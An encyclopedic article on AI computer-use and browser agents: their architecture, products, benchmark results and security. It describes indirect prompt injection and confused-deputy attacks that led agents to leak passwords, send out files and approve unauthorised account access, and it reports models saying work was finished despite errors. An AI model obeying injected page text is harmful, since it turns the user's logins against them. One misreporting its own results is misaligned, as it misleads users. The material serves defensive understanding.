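# Computer-use AI agents and the security of browser automation since 2024

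## How a language model operates a computer or browser

A computer-use agent is a language model with control of a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard, and often its files and command line. A browser agent is a language model that operates a web browser. A person gives either kind of agent a goal in ordinary language, such as filling in an expense form, and the model works out the clicks and keystrokes. Unlike older automation software, which repeats steps that a programmer fixed in advance, an agent chooses each step based on what is currently on the screen.

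A language model on its own takes in text and images and produces text, one fragment (a "token") at a time, so it cannot move a cursor itself. The software around the model, called the harness, makes it an agent by supplying screenshots or page text and carrying out the model's actions. The harness also applies safeguards. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of the field, divide every such system into the model, the harness, the environment it acts on and the user who delegates the task. They point out that changing the harness can alter what a system does even when the model stays the same, so a test result applies to the model and harness together.

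Anthropic released the first public beta of computer use from a leading developer on 22 October 2024. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (Anthropic, 2024) reports that the model completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test on ordinary desktop software, working from screenshots alone. People completed 72.4% in the original OSWorld study. Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, singled out the model's new ability to return the exact position of a button in a picture of a screen. Those scores are now out of date. By late 2026 Anthropic had dropped the beta requirement for its current models, and OpenAI and Google were publishing developer guides to much the same design.

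### One task, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to download last month's invoice from an electricity supplier's website. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available actions. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use*, the model's first reply is often just a request for a screenshot. The harness takes one and returns it. The model locates the "Billing" link in the screenshot and replies with a short structured message that specifies a left click and its pixel coordinates. The harness turns the message into a real mouse click, and the billing page loads. The harness then sends the model a screenshot of the new page, and the model looks for the right month.

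Anthropic's *Computer use tool* calls this cycle the agent loop, its usual name. The loop ends when the model replies in plain text without requesting an action, or when the harness reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The model often requests several actions at once, such as clicking, typing and then taking a screenshot. The harness runs them in order, stops at the first failure and reports which ones ran, so the model can replan.

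Clicking "Download" may not visibly change the page. In the browser version of the tool, described in Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the harness therefore reports the download in text. It sends one line when the download starts and another when it finishes, with the file's address and, if the developer supplies them, its size and location. In Google's *Computer Use*, the harness returns the page's current address with each screenshot. A separate safety system may also mark a proposed action as needing the user's confirmation before the harness runs it.

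The model controls the browser only through the harness, so the harness is the natural place for checks. When a person must approve consequential actions, Anthropic tells developers to put the check before each action, not just before each reply, because one batch of actions can complete a multistep operation. The model also learns what happened in the browser only from what the harness sends back. Anthropic warns that its model, Claude, sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result. OpenAI says that the conversation and the browser have separate records, so resuming the conversation does not restore a browser session or a login.

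### What the model receives of a page

Screenshots work for anything with a display, which is why *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark spanning desktop, phone and web tasks, relies on them alone for its main results. A screenshot shows roughly what a person at the same screen would see, including layout, images and the order in which windows overlap. Developers often have to shrink the picture before sending it, which loses fine detail, so Anthropic gives the model a zoom action for small text. *Building Browser Agents* (2025), by Vardanyan, the founder of a browser-agent company, describes tests of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent. In October 2025, Atlas sometimes took several minutes to pick a date from a calendar with 24-pixel cells. Screenshots also leave out sound, movement and anything further down the page.

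The harness can instead give the model the page's code, either the HTML that the site sends or the DOM, the browser's live tree of the page's elements. This code is complete but excessively long. Vardanyan found that a single labelled text box in an online form could take more than 100 lines. The length costs money and fills the limited space a model has for input, and *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) ruled out full page code for this reason.

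The more serious security problem is that page code contains text no visitor sees. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) lists where such text is found. Browsers never display comments and metadata. They render other text, but people can't read it because it is tiny, matches its background or lies beneath another element. An agent that reads the code may receive this text while its user, looking at the same page, has no sign that it exists. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) also contrasts agents that read code with agents that read screenshots, whose view is close to a person's.

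Browsers also build an accessibility tree, a simplified outline of the page for screen readers and other assistive software. It gives each element's role and label, such as a button called "Download". In the tree, Vardanyan's 100-line text box shrinks to two entries. Anthropic notes that reading the tree of a typical page often costs less than a screenshot. But the tree relies on the site's own labels, and many sites leave buttons without them. The tree also may not show which element covers which, so an agent can click on something behind an open dialog. Google Sheets, Figma and Canva draw much of their interface on a canvas, a drawing surface with no separate elements for the tree to list.

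Many harnesses therefore mix these views. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) compares agents that receive only a screenshot with agents that also receive a numbered list of the page's interactive elements. Vardanyan's agent combines the tree with occasional screenshots. He reports that it completed about 85% of 53 browser challenges, compared with 95.7% for people.

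### How the model acts

A model that clicks by coordinates can click anything visible on the screen, including items drawn on a canvas. Anthropic's models give coordinates in screenshot pixels, while Google's use a 1,000 by 1,000 grid that the harness scales to the real screen. The click lands on something else if the harness gets the scaling wrong, or if an advertisement loads after the screenshot and pushes the page down.

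A model can identify what to click by element reference instead of screen coordinates. The harness tags every element in the accessibility tree, the model replies with a tag, and the harness clicks the matching element. Playwright, a browser-automation tool, offers agents commands of this kind. A reference to a download link still works if the layout shifts, but it expires once the page changes substantially, and the model must then read the page again. Content missing from the tree has no reference, so the agent must use coordinates to click it.

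Browser commands let the model open an address, switch tabs or set the value of a form field directly, without using the pointer. Anthropic defines 31 tools for its browser agent, including these commands, and leaves four off unless a developer enables them. One of the four runs the model's own JavaScript in the page with all the page's privileges, including access to its cookies (small files in which a browser often keeps proof of login). Another uploads files. Anthropic says it leaves these two off by default because they expand what a manipulated page could make Claude do.

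Finally, the model can write code or shell commands for the harness to run. OpenAI recommends code for GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models. A single script with loops and conditions can replace many rounds of clicking, and shell commands can reach files and programs that have no graphical interface. Scripts are harder to oversee, however. A harness can hold a click on "Pay" until the user approves it, but a script may click the same button partway through its run, so the developer has to build the approval check into the environment where the script runs.

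Zhu and Cai describe a general trade-off between structured calls and mouse clicks. A structured call to a service names the operation and its details, and the service can check both. A mouse click works in almost any software, but its effect depends on timing, window layout and which field has the focus. They recommend using structured calls where they exist and applying the same rules to clicks, since an agent could otherwise use the mouse to get around the controls.

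### Requests and web pages in one stream

The harness adds whatever it captures to the same input as the user's request. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this input as a single continuous run of tokens: the developer's instructions, the user's words, the earlier conversation, the model's own reasoning and any web pages it has fetched. Tags mark where each part begins and ends, and also indicate its rank. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the model should treat material from tools, including web pages, as information and never follow instructions in it. The model respects this ranking only because it was trained to, and no built-in mechanism stops it from acting on a sentence in the wrong part. Anthropic warns that instructions inside images can also override the user's, so screenshots carry the same risk.

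Databases once had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with queries that specify in advance which part is data, so that the database can never execute it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models can't separate data from instructions in this way, because they only predict the next token from the text so far. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares the problem to one in older telephone networks, which carried control signals on the same line as voices, so that a caller could operate the switch by whistling. The fix was a separate channel for control signals, which language models don't have.

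In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in content an agent reads, such as a page or email, which the agent then follows as if the user had given them. It is called "indirect" because the attacker never addresses the model. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's software to approve it. For the invoice agent, the text could be in an advertisement on the supplier's site or in the invoice itself.

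Training protects models quite well against familiar injections. When Ye and colleagues hid an ordinary injection in a web page, most of the models they tested obeyed it in 0–2% of attempts, and the weakest did in 26%. But they suspect that models resist by recognising well-known attacks, not by tracking who is speaking. They trained a classifier to identify the source of a text from a model's internal activity, using identical passages that differed only in their tags. They then gave the models text that was written like a user's message but tagged as a tool's output. In one model, the classifier still rated this text 87.6% "user", compared with 99.7% when it was tagged as a user's. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion between sources was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement on most commercial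 agents because they lack access to the models' internals, but the result agrees with what David C argued from the design alone.

Developers do not claim to have solved the problem. In October 2024 Willison quoted Anthropic's warning that Claude would in some circumstances follow commands found in content, even when they conflicted with the user's instructions. Anthropic has since trained its models to resist such commands and added classifiers that scan tool results, but its December 2026 documentation still includes nearly the same warning.

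### Terms for describing an attack

A threat model describes who might attack, what they control, what they want and what must be protected. For the invoice task, a threat model might assume an attacker who wants the customer's account details and can place text on a page but cannot access the harness or the user's computer.

The task also needs a logged-in session, in which the browser holds credentials that let it act as the user on a site. An agent working in that session can do much of what the user could do there. When a task can't be done without logging in, Anthropic advises using a dedicated account with few privileges and having a person confirm any change to the account.

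Browsers tell websites apart by origin, which combines the protocol (such as https), the host name and the port number. Under the same-origin policy, browsers stop one website from reading or changing another's content.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. In one small comparison on a calendar site, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* records 9 successes in 104 attempts, or 8.7%, against Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model. The same agent completed its legitimate task only 13 times, so the low attack success rate may partly reflect a limited ability to carry out any instructions.

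An attacker's chance of success also grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has an 8.7% chance of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.087)¹⁰, or about 60%. Some testers therefore report a scenario-level success rate, which is the share of test scenarios in which at least one of the allowed attempts succeeded.

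## Products that let models control computers and browsers

What an attacker can gain from a hijacked agent depends on which accounts and files the agent can reach. Some agents work on an empty virtual machine (a simulated computer) with no accounts open, while others work in a browser where the user is already logged in to email and a bank. Between October 2024 and late 2026, the main developers gave their agents more direct access to users' own accounts and files.

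The products fall into five types according to where the agent runs. With a developer interface, customers connect a company's model to a computer they supply. A remote agent works in a browser or virtual machine on the company's servers. A browser extension adds an agent to a browser the user already has, while an agentic browser has the agent built in. A desktop agent runs on the user's computer and can reach files and often other programs.

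### Developer interfaces and open-source tools

Anthropic released a computer-use beta for developers on 22 October 2024. They could reach Claude through Anthropic's API, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI, but had to provide the machine it would control. Asana, Canva and DoorDash were among the companies already trying it. Replit, which makes programming software, was using it to check apps while its own agent built them. Anthropic called the feature experimental and suggested starting with low-risk tasks, since Claude had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming.

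The developer decides which accounts such an agent can use. An agent that tests a website may need none, while one that processes invoices may need a login to the company's accounting system. OpenAI opened a similar interface to developers in March 2025, and Google followed in October. In April 2025 Microsoft announced computer use for Copilot Studio, its tool for building business agents. Microsoft aimed the feature at repetitive data entry that companies had long automated with scripts.

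Open-source software gives developers the same choice without tying them to one company's models. Browser Use, a widely used library, connects a model to either a fresh browser or one that already holds the developer's logins. The project also runs its own test on live websites, with tasks that involve forms, PDFs and downloaded files. In Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 80% of the tasks, 12 percentage points more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 100 tasks cost $580.87 in model fees, or nearly $6 each.

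### Remote browsers and virtual machines

OpenAI released Operator, its first agent for consumers, to US subscribers of ChatGPT Pro on 23 January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), it used its own browser to look at pages, type, click and scroll. Willison (2025), in *Introducing Operator*, described it as a cloud-based service for people paying $200 a month, with an interface much like Anthropic's demonstration from October 2024. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the model behind Operator combined GPT-4o's ability to interpret images with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

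Operator's browser ran on OpenAI's servers, so the agent could not access the files on a user's computer or the accounts open in the user's own browser. But most errands require an account. A user who wanted groceries delivered, for example, had to log in to the shop in the remote browser, which gave the agent access to the logged-in session. The separation therefore protected only the accounts that the user never opened there.

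On 17 July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT as "ChatGPT agent" and said the separate Operator site would close within weeks. The new agent had a virtual computer with a command line as well as a browser, and could read from services the user connected, such as email. It could collect figures from several websites, analyse them with code and return a spreadsheet.

Google announced Project Mariner in December 2024, during what ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* (2025) describes as a slew of agent announcements. Mariner began as an experimental Chrome extension for a small group of testers, and it could act only in the tab the user had open. In May 2025 Google moved it to virtual machines in the cloud, where it could work on up to ten tasks at once while the user did something else. Google also opened it to US subscribers of its most expensive AI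 plan.

### Agents in the user's own browser

In July 2025, companies began putting agents in the browsers that people use every day. Users do not have to log in again, because the agent can work in sessions that are already open. One agent may therefore be able to reach every site where the user is logged in.

Perplexity, an AI search company, launched its Comet browser on 9 July 2025 for its highest-paying subscribers and made it free to everyone in October. Comet's assistant can read the open page, fill in forms and shop in the user's accounts, and Amazon later sued Perplexity over purchases the assistant made on its site. Later in July 2025, Microsoft added an experimental Copilot Mode to Edge. It could read all open tabs at once with the user's permission, and in October Microsoft began a US preview of actions such as making bookings. Anthropic released a browser extension, Claude for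 Chrome (later renamed Claude in Chrome), to 1,000 subscribers on 26 August 2025 so that it could study attacks on the extension before a wider release. By December all paying subscribers could install it.

Google added an agent to Chrome, the most widely used browser, in stages. When Gemini in Chrome reached US desktop users in September 2025, it could answer questions about open tabs but not act on them. In January 2026 Google gave US subscribers "auto browse", which can carry out a task across several sites and, if the user agrees, sign in with passwords saved in Chrome.

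OpenAI released a browser, ChatGPT Atlas, for macOS on 21 October 2025. In *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), OpenAI invited new users to import their saved passwords, bookmarks and browsing history. Anyone could use the browser, but only paying customers could use its agent. The agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or open other programs. It could act on sites using the user's logged-in accounts, though OpenAI also offered a logged-out mode. OpenAI warned in the announcement that its safeguards would not stop every indirect prompt injection, and that a successful one could steal data from sites where the user was logged in.

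Atlas lasted less than a year. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI announced that the browser would stop working on 9 August (Android Authority, *OpenAI is shutting down the ChatGPT Atlas browser*, 2026). OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directs users to the ChatGPT desktop app for longer tasks and to a Chrome extension or sidebar for help while browsing. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* adds that the same update included a new cloud browser for agents. OpenAI thus dropped its separate browser but kept the agent. OpenAI lists downloads among the desktop app's features, and Atlas's agent launched without them, so the replacement is less restricted in at least that respect.

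### Desktop agents

Desktop agents can work with the user's files as well as a browser. Microsoft announced one for Windows, Copilot Actions, in October 2025 and offered it first to testers of early Windows versions. It runs in a separate desktop session under its own Windows account, so it does not automatically have all of the user's access. It can still read and change files in common folders such as Documents and Downloads.

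Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a preview for some of its Mac subscribers. A user picks a folder, and Claude can read, edit and create files in it, for instance to turn photographs of receipts into an expense sheet. Paired with Claude in Chrome, it can also work on websites. By June 2026, *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark paper by XLANG Lab and collaborators, listed Cowork, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw as agents that browse, manage files, run code and operate desktop programs. Codex began as a programming tool, but coding agents and computer-use agents are now largely the same kind of product.

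The table compares the main products. Where a product's availability has changed, the last column gives the date of the change.

| Product | Where it runs | What it can see | What it can do | User's logged-in sessions | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic computer use | Developer's machine | Screenshots | Click and type; run commands if the developer allows it | Only accounts the developer opens | Offered in December 2026 |
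| Browser Use | Developer's machine or a server | Page elements, screenshots | Click, type, download files | Optional | Open source |
| Operator | Remote browser | Pages in its own browser | Click, type, scroll | Only those opened remotely | Became part of ChatGPT agent in July 2025 |
| ChatGPT agent | Remote virtual machine | Pages, uploaded files, connected services | Browse, run code, create files | Only those opened remotely | Launched July 2025; new cloud browser July 2026 |
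| Project Mariner | Chrome extension, later remote machines | Web pages | Click, type, scroll | The user's at first, later only those opened remotely | US subscribers from May 2025 |
| Claude in Chrome | Browser extension | Pages in the user's Chrome | Click, fill in forms, navigate | Yes | All paid plans from December 2025 |
| Comet | Built into the browser | Open pages | Click, fill in forms, shop | Yes | Free from October 2025 |
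| Copilot in Edge | Built into the browser | Open tabs, with permission | Navigate, make bookings | Yes, with permission | US preview of actions from October 2025 |
| Gemini in Chrome | Built into the browser | Open tabs | Complete tasks across sites | Yes | Actions for US subscribers from January 2026 |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Built into the browser | Open pages, optional browsing memories | Click and type, but not download files or run code | Yes, except in logged-out mode | Shutdown date 9 August 2026 |
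| ChatGPT desktop app | User's computer | Several tabs | Navigate, download files | Supports account logins | OpenAI's main replacement for Atlas |
| Claude Cowork | User's computer | Chosen folders, desktop programs | Edit files, run code, operate programs | Yes, through Claude in Chrome | Preview from January 2026 |
| Copilot Actions in Windows | User's computer, separate account | Common folders, programs | Edit files, operate programs | Not automatically | Preview for testers from late 2025 |

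### How well agents complete short tasks

The most cited measure of these agents' ability is OSWorld, created by researchers at the University of Hong Kong and three other institutions. It gives an agent a written task on a virtual machine with ordinary programs, such as the LibreOffice office suite, the image editor GIMP and Chrome. The agent works for a limited number of steps, then a script checks the machine's state and marks the task as passed or failed. According to *OSWORLD 2.0*, the median OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, and agents need about 30 steps on average.

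Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% on the *OSWorld* test in October 2024, compared with 7.8% for the next-best system that used only screenshots. Its score rose to 22.0% when Anthropic allowed it more steps. The model behind Operator reached 38.1% in January 2025. According to the project site, researchers corrected faulty tasks and renamed the test OSWorld-Verified on 28 July 2025, so later scores are not strictly comparable with earlier ones.

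By June 2026 the best models scored above 80%. The trade magazine R&D World (2026) collected the developers' own figures of 85.0% for Claude Fable 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5. Results checked by the OSWorld team are similar. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results from 7 August, lists Fable 5 at 86.0% and a specialised system called Intelligence-Indeed Agent at 90.2%. Both are well above the human score of 72.4% on the original tasks.

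A high score does not necessarily show skill with a mouse. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that about 15% of the tasks require only a terminal, a window for typing commands. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the intended clicking with commands and Python scripts. Fable 5 scored 86.0% in a category for models with no separate channel for code. That partly answers the objection, but an agent can still open a terminal on the screen and type into it. Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of tasks. If that is still true of the current version, a score near 90% is about as high as the test can usefully measure.

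Newer tests of short browser tasks also fail to separate the best models. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks that the benchmarking firm built for this purpose in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98% using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. The top models did slightly better, at a half to a third of the cost, when given code tools instead of a browser. The remaining errors came mostly from misread values on the screen, and the models usually reported the work as finished anyway, so a user who read only the closing message would miss those errors.

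### Longer tasks and partial credit

The OSWorld team released OSWorld 2.0, a much harder test, on 26 June 2026. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim on an old company website. It reads the company's guidelines, finds receipts in an email account, matches them to bank charges and looks up employee details in an earlier report. A new email may arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain, and the agent should ask the user about a discrepancy before submitting. The email, banking and other services are copies that the researchers run, so the tasks don't change when a real website does.

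Because a single pass or fail would reveal little about tasks this long, each task has a list of checkpoints, 27 on average, such as whether a certain field contains the right amount. According to Epoch AI, binary accuracy, or the strict score, is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed per task, with some checkpoints weighted more heavily.

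Partial and strict scores can differ widely. If a task has 27 equally weighted checkpoints and the agent passes 26, it gets 96% under partial scoring and zero under strict scoring. The missed checkpoint could be a small formatting error or the wrong amount of money. In the researchers' own runs, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with a partial score of 54.8% and a strict score of 20.6%. It had scored about 83% on OSWorld-Verified.

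Combining the two scores also shows how close an agent came on the tasks it did not finish. Finished tasks earn full credit, so Opus 4.8 must have earned about 43% of the credit on the others: (54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) ≈ 0.43. The same calculation gives about 62% for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's September 2026 model. By this measure, newer agents finish more tasks and get further on the rest.

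Scores rose quickly after June, but they come from different versions of the test. Steel.dev, which sells browser infrastructure for agents, keeps a table of published results and explains why many of them are not comparable. The researchers changed tasks and grading in August. OpenAI and Google report results on a subset that runs offline, and Anthropic modified some tasks and grading for its Fable 5.1 run. Other figures come from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard of Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, and from the software company Vellum, which reproduces a later comparison by Anthropic.

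| Model | Who ran the test | Partial score | Strict score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark's creators | 54.8% | 20.6% | *OSWORLD 2.0* |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% | Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, at launch | 70.6% | Not given | Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, later comparison | 75.4% | 39.6% | Vellum |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 77.7% | 44.3% | Snorkel AI |
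| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% | Steel.dev |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, offline subset | 69.2% | Not given | Steel.dev |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, offline subset | 72.6% | Not given | Steel.dev |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, modified tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% | Steel.dev |

Claude Opus 5 appears in the table four times, with partial scores spanning more than nine points and strict scores spanning almost 13. These spreads are wider than the gap between most of the leading models, so the table doesn't show which of them is best. On every strict score in the table, even the strongest agents fail to complete more than half of these long tasks, although the partial scores alone suggest that they are about three-quarters of the way there.

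Task length accounts for a large part of the difficulty. In the June runs, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models that *OSWORLD 2.0* compares by task length finished a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. The models often failed because they forgot a condition in the instructions, missed a message that arrived during the task or guessed when they should have asked the user. They rarely failed because they couldn't operate a program. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes.

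Long tasks were also expensive, at about $72 each for Opus 4.8 and $25 for GPT-5.5. Speed has since improved. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a higher partial score.

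## How the threat model differs from scripted automation and web scraping

Companies have long used scripted automation, which drives a browser or desktop by instructions fixed in advance, to test their sites and copy data between business systems. Web scrapers fetch pages and extract data from them, usually without using anyone's account. Both have their own security problems, but an attacker who controls only the text on a page can normally do no more than feed them bad data. The same attacker may be able to give a computer-use agent instructions, which it then carries out using its user's logins.

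### Scripted automation

Selenium and Playwright are widely used tools for scripting a browser. Robotic process automation (RPA) does similar work in offices, such as moving figures from invoices into an accounting program.

The most valuable thing to steal is usually the script's login. Many scripts save a logged-in session to a file to avoid logging in every time, and an attacker who obtains that file can use the account without touching the script. Playwright's documentation page *Authentication* warns that someone could use the file's cookies to impersonate the account holder, and it strongly advises against keeping the file in a code repository, even a private one.

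Attackers can also tamper with the script or the software it depends on. Most scripts use packages that other people publish, and a malicious package can run code on every machine that installs it. On 11 May 2026, the hacking group TeamPCP compromised packages from several publishers, including the RPA company UiPath. Wiz's *Mini Shai Hulud Strikes Again* (2026) reports that a bug stopped the malware from working in the UiPath packages. Before that finding, OSV's *MAL-2026-3536* (2026), a vulnerability-database record for one of them, recommended treating any computer that had installed it as fully compromised and replacing every key stored there. Attackers sometimes publish their own malicious package under a plausible name. GitLab's *Malicious code in playwright-test-plugin (npm)* describes one that stole login tokens and other credentials.

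If the browser has an unpatched flaw, a malicious page may be able to run code on the computer, whether a person or a script opened the page. For ChromeDriver, the program Selenium uses to control Chrome, Google's *Security considerations* recommends current versions, a container or virtual machine, and a test account with no access to sensitive data. It also recommends a firewall, since anyone who can connect to ChromeDriver can control the browser.

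Many failures in scripted automation involve no attacker. If a site moves a field or renames a button, the script may stop or type into the wrong box. Page text can also corrupt the script's data. If a supplier's page shows a false price, an RPA script will copy it into the accounts. A script may also take a different path because of what it reads, for example by skipping an invoice marked "paid". But the programmer wrote both paths, and an attacker can't add another by writing a persuasive sentence on the page.

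### Web scrapers

A typical scraper has no login to steal. Its owner mainly needs to keep the data accurate and the cost of collecting it low. Someone who controls a page can poison the data with false prices or planted text. Site owners can also set traps, using links that people can't see to detect automated visitors or endless generated pages to waste a scraper's time. The worst outcome is usually a bad dataset or a large computing bill, though the damage can spread if a business uses the data to set its own prices. Scraper owners usually protect themselves by comparing several sources, rejecting implausible values and limiting how many pages they take from one site.

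Complaints about scrapers come more often from site owners, who say that scrapers add load to their servers and take their content. Many owners publish a robots.txt file that asks crawlers to avoid certain pages. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) points out that this convention was designed for crawlers, not for software that acts on its own.

### What changes when a model chooses the actions

In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who can only put content where the agent will read it, such as in a public comment, an advertisement or a shared document. The attacker can't alter the agent's code or the user's request, take over the browser session or see the model's reasoning. Such an attacker would be little more than a nuisance to a script, but the attacks made four agents, among them Operator and Browser Use, cause nine kinds of harm between them, including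 leaking passwords, sending out local files and posting as the user. Success rates ranged from 80% to 100% across several models. Developers have since replaced many of those models, but similar attacks still worked in 2026.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) points out that a web page is both where an agent acts and an input to its reasoning. An attacker can therefore change an agent's plan with text that a script would only copy or ignore. The text doesn't have to look like a command to a machine. *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* argues that research on prompt injection has overlooked scams originally written for people. For example, a fake security warning has no effect on a script that looks only for a price, but an agent can read the warning and treat it as real.

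Agents also behave less predictably. A script normally does the same thing each time it loads the same page, so its developer can test a risky step and expect the result to hold. An agent may choose a different route on each run. Zhu and Cai cite τ-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, in which systems that sometimes completed a task were much less reliable when they had to complete it every time. This variation makes security testing harder. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of ten, a tester has about a 35% chance of seeing ten safe runs in a row (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

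An agent's authority is usually broader than a script's. A company can give an invoice script an account that only downloads invoices, but people use agents partly because they can't list every step in advance. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that even a single click may follow a link or delete an account, and that the harness can't predict which because the effect depends on the site's own code. The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* explains that an agent with access to several sites can also carry data between them in ways the same-origin policy would otherwise prevent.

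The threat also depends on where the agent runs. Shapira and colleagues describe an attack that switches on the user's camera or microphone. It works only against agents installed as browser extensions, because they inherit permissions the user has already given to sites such as Google Meet. An agent that starts a clean browser on the user's computer lacks those permissions and the user's saved logins, but it can still reach local files.

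Finally, one page can affect every agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read a comment and 1% of them obey it, one post redirects about 100 agents. Poisoned packages can spread further. Wiz notes that one library affected by the May 2026 attack had about 12 million downloads a week. But to poison an established package, an attacker must first break into its publisher's systems or accounts, while posting a comment often takes only a free account.

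The older risks remain. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* reports that many agentic browsers run on versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. An attacker could use injected text to send the agent to a page that exploits an unpatched flaw.

### The confused deputy

Computer scientists named this kind of problem the "confused deputy" decades before browser agents existed. The deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority for their own purposes.

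The name comes from an incident Norm Hardy recounted in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It happened at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to the directory where it kept usage statistics, and that directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

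Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources but could not keep them apart. It should have used its own permission for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output. The code had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy proposed using capabilities, single objects that each identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user must then give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

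A logged-in agent acts with the authority of the user's session, but the page can supply the target, such as a button to press or an address to send data to. Showing strangers' comments in a logged-in browser was fairly safe until people added an agent that might treat those comments as instructions.

Cross-site request forgery is an earlier example of a confused deputy attack. A malicious site causes the user's browser to send a request to another site, and the browser attaches the user's cookies. Sites defend against this by checking that the request came from their own form. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) explains that this check doesn't catch a misled agent, because the agent opens the genuine form and submits it as the user would.

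Hossen tested this with agents built on Browser Use and running Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page. A two-sentence note on the page led the agent to a screen where an outside application requested access to the user's account, and the agent approved the request. In the other, the user asked the agent to finish any pending setup tasks, and the page supplied an outside address to receive the account's billing data. The agents completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs. When Hossen replaced the note with a harmless one, they completed it in none of the 92 runs.

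These results look much worse than those of Ye and colleagues, whose ordinary injection rarely worked on most models. One likely reason is that Hossen's note never told the agent to abandon its task, and approving access looked like part of the work. Even when Claude Haiku 4.5 was told that only the user's task could authorise access, 7 of 10 attacks on the approval screen succeeded. In another test, the user authorised access to one account while the page requested access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve access to the account the page requested in all five runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

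Hossen then moved the check to the service that received the request. Before each run, the service got a list of exactly what the user's task authorised, such as one application's access to one account. The agents were as easy to mislead as before and sent the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs, but the service rejected every one. It accepted all 73 requests that the user had authorised. This supports Hardy's diagnosis, since the harm stopped once the service checked what the page had led the agent to request against what the user had authorised.

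The experiment was simpler than conditions on the real web. Hossen ran the service himself, without a login step, and gave it the correct list directly. A real service would need a way to receive that list, and software would have to work it out from an ordinary request and would make some mistakes. The main tests used only one note per scenario, and the success rate varied when Hossen tried other wordings and models.

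David C accepts the comparison with a confused deputy but is less hopeful about a fix. He argues that programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, whereas a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". He recommends fixed limits on what the system can do, and passes on the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule would be safe but hard to apply to browsing, because an agent that read a stranger's comment on the electricity supplier's site would lose the right to download its own user's invoice.

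### One comment and three visitors

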